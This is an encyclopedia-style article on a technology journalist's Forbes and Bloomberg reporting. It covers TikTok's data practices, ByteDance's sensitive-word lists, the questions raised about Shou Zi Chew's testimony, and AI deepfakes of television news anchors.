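At the time, the Biden administration wanted ByteDance to sell its stake in TikTok, because Chinese law could compel the company to hand over Americans' data. TikTok instead offered Project Texas, a plan to keep protected American data on servers run by Oracle, a US company, and to let only a separate American subsidiary use it.

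### Indian users' data after the ban

India banned TikTok in 2020, when about 150 million people there used it every month. On 21 March 2023, Levine reported that TikTok and ByteDance employees could still look up those users' data.

91mobiles' *How can TikTok still access Indian users' data?* reports that a current employee told Levine about this access, Forbes examined some of TikTok and ByteDance's internal programs, and a second source independently confirmed the access. One program, which an employee called "NSA-To-Go" after the American spy agency, could list a user's closest connections on TikTok and details identifying them, and it still brought up profiles of people in India. DT Next's summary of the story said that almost anyone with basic access to the companies' tools could retrieve such data, and that ByteDance had more than 110,000 employees.

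TikTok replied that it had "steadfastly complied" with India's order and had strict internal controls on access, retention and deletion. The claim of compliance doesn't contradict Levine's reporting, because a company can withdraw its app from a country and still keep the records.

Two days after her report, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committee later asked in writing whether TikTok still held data on Indian citizens and, if so, why Congress should trust it to delete Americans' data on time. In TikTok's *Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (2023), the company answered only that it had complied with the order, which "relates only to preventing public access to the platform in India". TikTok did not say whether it still held the data, but its answer reads more like a reason for keeping the data than a denial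 of having it. The answer also showed that the ban some in Congress wanted would stop TikTok from collecting more data without recovering what it already had. Levine's evidence concerned access to the data and did not establish that anyone had misused an Indian user's records.

### ByteDance's "sensitive words"

On 1 May, Levine (2023) turned to content moderation in *TikTok Parent ByteDance's 'Sensitive Words' Tool Monitors Discussion Of China, Trump, Uyghurs*. Internal documents showed that ByteDance staff in China ran a tool containing lists of words to look for on the company's apps. Four days later, Forbes published the hundreds of lists so that readers could check them.

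Companies commonly use such lists to find child sexual abuse material or harassment, according to the Washington Examiner's *TikTok parent company monitors 'sensitive words,' including Uyghurs and Trump*. Many of ByteDance's lists were political, with titles including "Trump Directed Prohibited Words", "Special prohibited words for Xi and Peng" and "TikTok audio sensitive words in Tibet region". A science and medicine category was largely about China and Covid-19, according to the Tampa Free Press, and included "leaked experiment" and "pangolin", an animal some people suspected of passing the virus to humans.

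More than fifty of the lists had "TikTok" or "US" in their names, but TikTok told Levine that those lists had never applied to it. ByteDance spokesperson Jennifer Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the tool for moderating TikTok was "completely separate" from those for products in mainland China. But experts had told Forbes it was almost impossible to make sure that the strict settings for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, didn't affect TikTok.

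A list's name suggests its intended purpose but doesn't prove that anyone used it. Levine also reported that TikTok and ByteDance collected data on the "hit rate" of sensitive or prohibited words, including information about the American users who posted them. That finding is harder to reconcile with the denial, because measuring a hit rate requires using the list. Even so, it is clearer evidence of monitoring than of suppression.

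Levine's wording was not always careful. In one Bluesky post that day, she wrote that the tool "appears to" use the lists to detect or suppress posts. Three minutes later she wrote that it "dictates what users can and cannot see". The evidence better supports the first version. One list concerned mixed couples of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, and Han Chinese, the country's majority. Human rights researchers had described many such marriages as coerced and had found wedding videos of these couples on Douyin. Forbes found similar videos when it searched TikTok, so the list had not kept them all off the app, whatever its purpose.

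### Creators' tax records and Chew's testimony

The third report, on 30 May, had by far the largest effect. To be paid for their videos through TikTok's Creator Fund, popular users had to provide tax details. Levine reported that TikTok had stored financial information about its biggest American and European stars, including Social Security numbers, on servers in China, along with that of outside vendors. According to a trove of internal documents and several sources in different parts of the company, TikTok paid both groups through ByteDance's tools, and ByteDance employees could access the records. The practice affected thousands of people and businesses.

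But in March, when a member of Congress asked Chew whether American users' data was stored in China, he had answered, "No, storage has always been in Virginia and Singapore." He later made the same claim about "American data" in general. Senator Marco Rubio's office (2023) quoted both answers in a letter to the Attorney General.

Chew was more guarded about access to the data than about where it was stored. Representative Bob Latta pressed him on whether ByteDance employees in China could currently access American users' data. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Chew said the answer would be no once Project Texas was complete, and started to say that some data still needed attention before Latta cut him off. Congress therefore already had reason to think that engineers in China could see some American data, but Levine added that some of it was stored there.

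TikTok first responded with one sentence, saying it remained confident in the accuracy of Chew's testimony. On 6 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent Chew fourteen questions. Their letter cited Levine's report by name (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2023). It also cited a New York Times investigation from the week before hers, which found that employees shared users' data on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system. The senators pointed out that Michael Beckerman, TikTok's head of public policy, had testified in 2021 that American user data was stored in the United States, with backups in Singapore.

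In its reply of 16 June, TikTok (2023) stood by both men and accused "the Forbes reporter" of conflating two kinds of data. It said Chew's testimony was about "protected" data, which the app collects from ordinary users, and not about contracts and related documents from creators who sign up to earn money. TikTok said it had negotiated an exception for these documents with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign-owned companies for security risks.

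The distinction does little to defend what Chew said, because he spoke of "American data", with no exception for creators, and used the word "always". A record of which videos someone watched does differ from a tax form, and any company that pays people has to keep the paperwork. But creators are users too, and a Social Security number is more sensitive than most of what the app collects. The exception also came from a draft agreement that the public had not seen, and CFIUS did not answer when Levine asked whether the agreement contained it.

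Her next article, headlined *TikTok Confirms Some U.S. User Data Is Stored In China*, overstated the reply. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reprinted the whole piece, including the headline, in a press release, *ICYMI TikTok Confirms To Blackburn And Blumenthal That Some U.S. User Data* (2023). Pixel Envy's *Personal Data About Paid U.S. TikTok Creators Is Probably Stored in China* objected that TikTok never acknowledged this in its letter and went out of its way to avoid giving that impression. Levine herself wrote in the third paragraph that TikTok "did not explicitly state" where it kept the creators' information. When the senators asked how long the Creator Fund data had been in China and why, the company referred them to an earlier answer and added that its tools for managing creators' accounts "are not user data repositories". Levine could accurately have reported that TikTok was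 asked directly and did not deny storing the data in China.

TikTok told the senators it was deleting older "protected" data from systems outside Oracle's. The follow-up noted that TikTok's definition of "protected" data did not cover the information creators had provided to get paid.

### The request for a perjury investigation

In a letter dated 31 May, which Levine reported the next day, Rubio, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether Chew had committed perjury. He also called TikTok a tool of Chinese espionage and said the government should ban it. Thirteen House Republicans made a similar request a week later.

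No perjury case appears to have followed. Perjury requires a witness to say something he does not believe is true, and Levine's documents showed where TikTok kept its records, not what Chew knew about them when he testified. A defence lawyer could also have used TikTok's distinction between users and creators, though it was a weak explanation to the public.

In a consumer protection case, the Federal Trade Commission referred two possible claims against TikTok to the Justice Department. One was that TikTok had misled consumers by not telling them that ByteDance employees in Beijing would have access to their personal and financial information, according to Time. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Drops TikTok Claims by FTC Over Misleading Consumers* (2024) reported in June that the department had decided to drop that claim and sue only over children's privacy. The department declined to explain why. In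 August 2026, TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million to settle the children's case without admitting wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The settlement needed a court's approval.

The department was still worried about data after it dropped the claim. In a July 2024 court filing, it accused TikTok of being able to gather information in bulk about users' views, Hadero and Tucker (2024) reported in *TikTok sent sensitive data on U.S. users to parent company ByteDance*. By then Patrick Spaulding Ryan, a former head of security compliance at TikTok who left in June 2022, had told Fortune (2024) that employees routinely shared user data on internal systems that ByteDance controlled, for testing and troubleshooting. "There's a front door that everyone is looking at", he said, but the way in was through employees. His account did not concern creators' tax forms, but it supports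 Levine's broader finding that American data reached ByteDance through everyday office tools.

TikTok closed the Creator Fund in the United States and three European countries on 16 December 2023. Levine's storage report was probably not the main reason. Sternlicht (2023), the Fortune reporter with a similar byline, mentioned Levine's finding in her article on the closure but wrote that the fund was controversial largely because it had failed to pay creators meaningful amounts.

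### AI copies of news anchors

In Levine's earlier stories, AI was mostly something that companies trained on other people's material, such as Loris's customer service software. On 12 October 2023 she wrote about ordinary social media users posting deepfakes, videos altered or generated by AI, in which real television journalists seemed to present invented news.

Her main example was Krishna Sahay, who had built an audience of millions on TikTok and YouTube. In one video, Anne-Marie Green of CBS News appears to introduce him as the only survivor of a school shooting. In another, an interviewer asks what was going through everyone's head, and he answers, "Bullets, duh!" Sahay had used the likenesses of more than a dozen anchors in videos that also mocked rape victims and the September 11 attacks.

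Many of Sahay's viewers presumably knew that they were watching a cruel joke, but other clips in the story could mislead people about a war, a purchase or a politician. Someone had put false audio over a real video of CNN's Clarissa Ward taking cover from rockets near the Israel-Gaza border, to undermine her reporting. An AI-generated Gayle King of CBS promoted a product that the real King had never heard of. Donald Trump and his son shared a fake clip of CNN's Anderson Cooper praising Trump in crude terms.

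To show how far the fakes spread, Levine compared one of Sahay's videos, which imitated *Face the Nation* presenter Margaret Brennan, with the programme's own TikTok posts. The fake got more than 300,000 likes, while the most popular video the programme's account posted that day got 7,000. This comparison covers only one pair of videos, and likes don't show whether viewers believed what they saw. Levine wrote that fakes drew more viewers than legitimate clips "in many cases", but she didn't give a broader count.

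TikTok banned Sahay while Forbes was reporting the story, but other users had reposted his videos and some of the originals remained on YouTube. TikTok said creators had to label realistic AI-generated content. Most of Sahay's videos had no such label. YouTube pointed to its policy against manipulated content that could cause serious harm. CNN would not discuss the fake news segments but condemned the false audio of Ward. CBS said it took its intellectual property rights very seriously, and the BBC said its lawyers acted whenever it learned of a deepfake.

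Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told Levine that anchors make good material for fakes because viewers already know and trust many of them, and even an unfamiliar face benefits from the familiar format. He thought the fakes looked very good to people scrolling quickly on a phone. Kevin Goldberg, a lawyer at the Freedom Forum, a nonprofit that defends free expression, was worried about the 2024 elections but warned against overreacting. He thought American law and society could handle the new medium. Levine noted that the worst predictions, of fakes that changed an election or a company's stock market launch, had not come true.

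Poynter, a journalism institute, pointed its readers to Levine's story and to one on the same subject in the Times. In late October, *Deepfake Video Impersonates VOA Russian Service Anchor, Underscoring AI Concerns* (Scott, 2023) described another case, a fake of a presenter at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. Three weeks later, *News Anchors Targeted By Deepfake Scammers On Facebook* (Barron's, 2023) reported on a series of advertisements, including one in which CNN's Wolf Blitzer seemed to sell a diabetes drug. Several of these cases were more like King's than Sahay's, in that scammers used a trusted face to sell something.

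### Emily Baker-White

For most of her time at Forbes, Levine had a colleague, Emily Baker-White, who also investigated TikTok. Baker-White, a lawyer who had worked on policy at Facebook and Spotify, joined from BuzzFeed News in July 2022, according to the New York Financial Writers' Association. The month before, she had used leaked audio from eighty internal TikTok meetings to show in a BuzzFeed story that staff in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. That October, she reported in Forbes that a ByteDance team had planned to use TikTok to monitor the location of particular Americans.

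ByteDance employees had been trying to find Baker-White's sources. TikTok told the House committee that between July and October 2022 they had obtained her IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where a device is, and compared them with employees' addresses. The company called this a "misguided effort" by four people who no longer worked there. They had used some of the same techniques on Cristina Criddle, a journalist in Britain. The committee also asked about two other Forbes journalists, neither of them Levine, and TikTok said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed their data.

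One of TikTok's complaints about Levine, in its June 2023 letter, was that Forbes habitually refused to show the company the documents behind a story. Withholding documents can make an allegation harder to answer, but internal documents can reveal who leaked them. Forbes had good reason not to give them to a company whose employees had recently used a reporter's data to look for her sources.

The two reporters' work overlapped most on data. Baker-White established much of what Congress knew about access from China to TikTok's data before Chew testified, and the U.S. House of Representatives included her articles in its record of the hearing. Levine's later report on creators provided evidence against his testimony. Blackburn and Blumenthal cited separate stories by the two women in their letter to Chew. The New York Financial Writers' Association later gave Baker-White its 2024 Impact Award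 for her TikTok coverage (Roush, 2025, *NYFWA Impact winner Baker-White discusses TikTok coverage*).

Forbes's best-known AI story of late 2023 was also Baker-White's. On 1 December she identified Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware startup Extropic, as the person behind @BasedBeffJezos, an anonymous account that was a leading voice of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development. The movement opposes AI safety, the field concerned with the risks of AI, and had attracted prominent supporters such as the investor Marc Andreessen, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Pirate Wires (2023) attacked Baker-White for revealing Verdon's identity against his wishes, and reported that she and her editors had judged doing so to be in the public interest. The account's influence on a policy debate made the argument for naming its owner stronger than it would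 be for an ordinary anonymous user, though Verdon's objection still deserved weight.

### Bloomberg

Levine left Forbes in October 2024. Tom Giles, who ran Bloomberg's technology coverage, told staff that she would join the social media team on 21 October to cover TikTok, reporting to Sarah Frier. She would start in New York and later move to Los Angeles. According to the memo that Roush printed, her scoops had "led to action by the U.S. government", appeared in lawsuits and prompted internal investigations at TikTok. The memo was written to announce a new hire, so its account may be generous. The lawsuits and an internal investigation are well documented, but the federal response to her data stories consisted mainly of letters from members of Congress.

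Giles also wrote that the Newswomen's Club of New York and the LA Press Club had honoured Levine's work, but did not name the prizes or the stories. Levine was teaching a course on technology journalism at the School of The New York Times, which her former employer set up.

She took over the beat six months after President Biden signed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it within a year. The deadline arrived in January 2025, the month Levine covered newly unsealed parts of Utah's complaint about TikTok Live. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law before 5 April, and later extended the delay to 19 June, according to a letter from the department. ByteDance did not complete its deal with American investors until January 2026.

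The deal put the new US company in charge of user data and moderation, the two subjects of Levine's 2023 reports. Creators submit tax forms and Social Security numbers to get paid, and in 2023 TikTok insisted that these were not user data. How much the deal protects creators depends partly on whether those records now count as user data.
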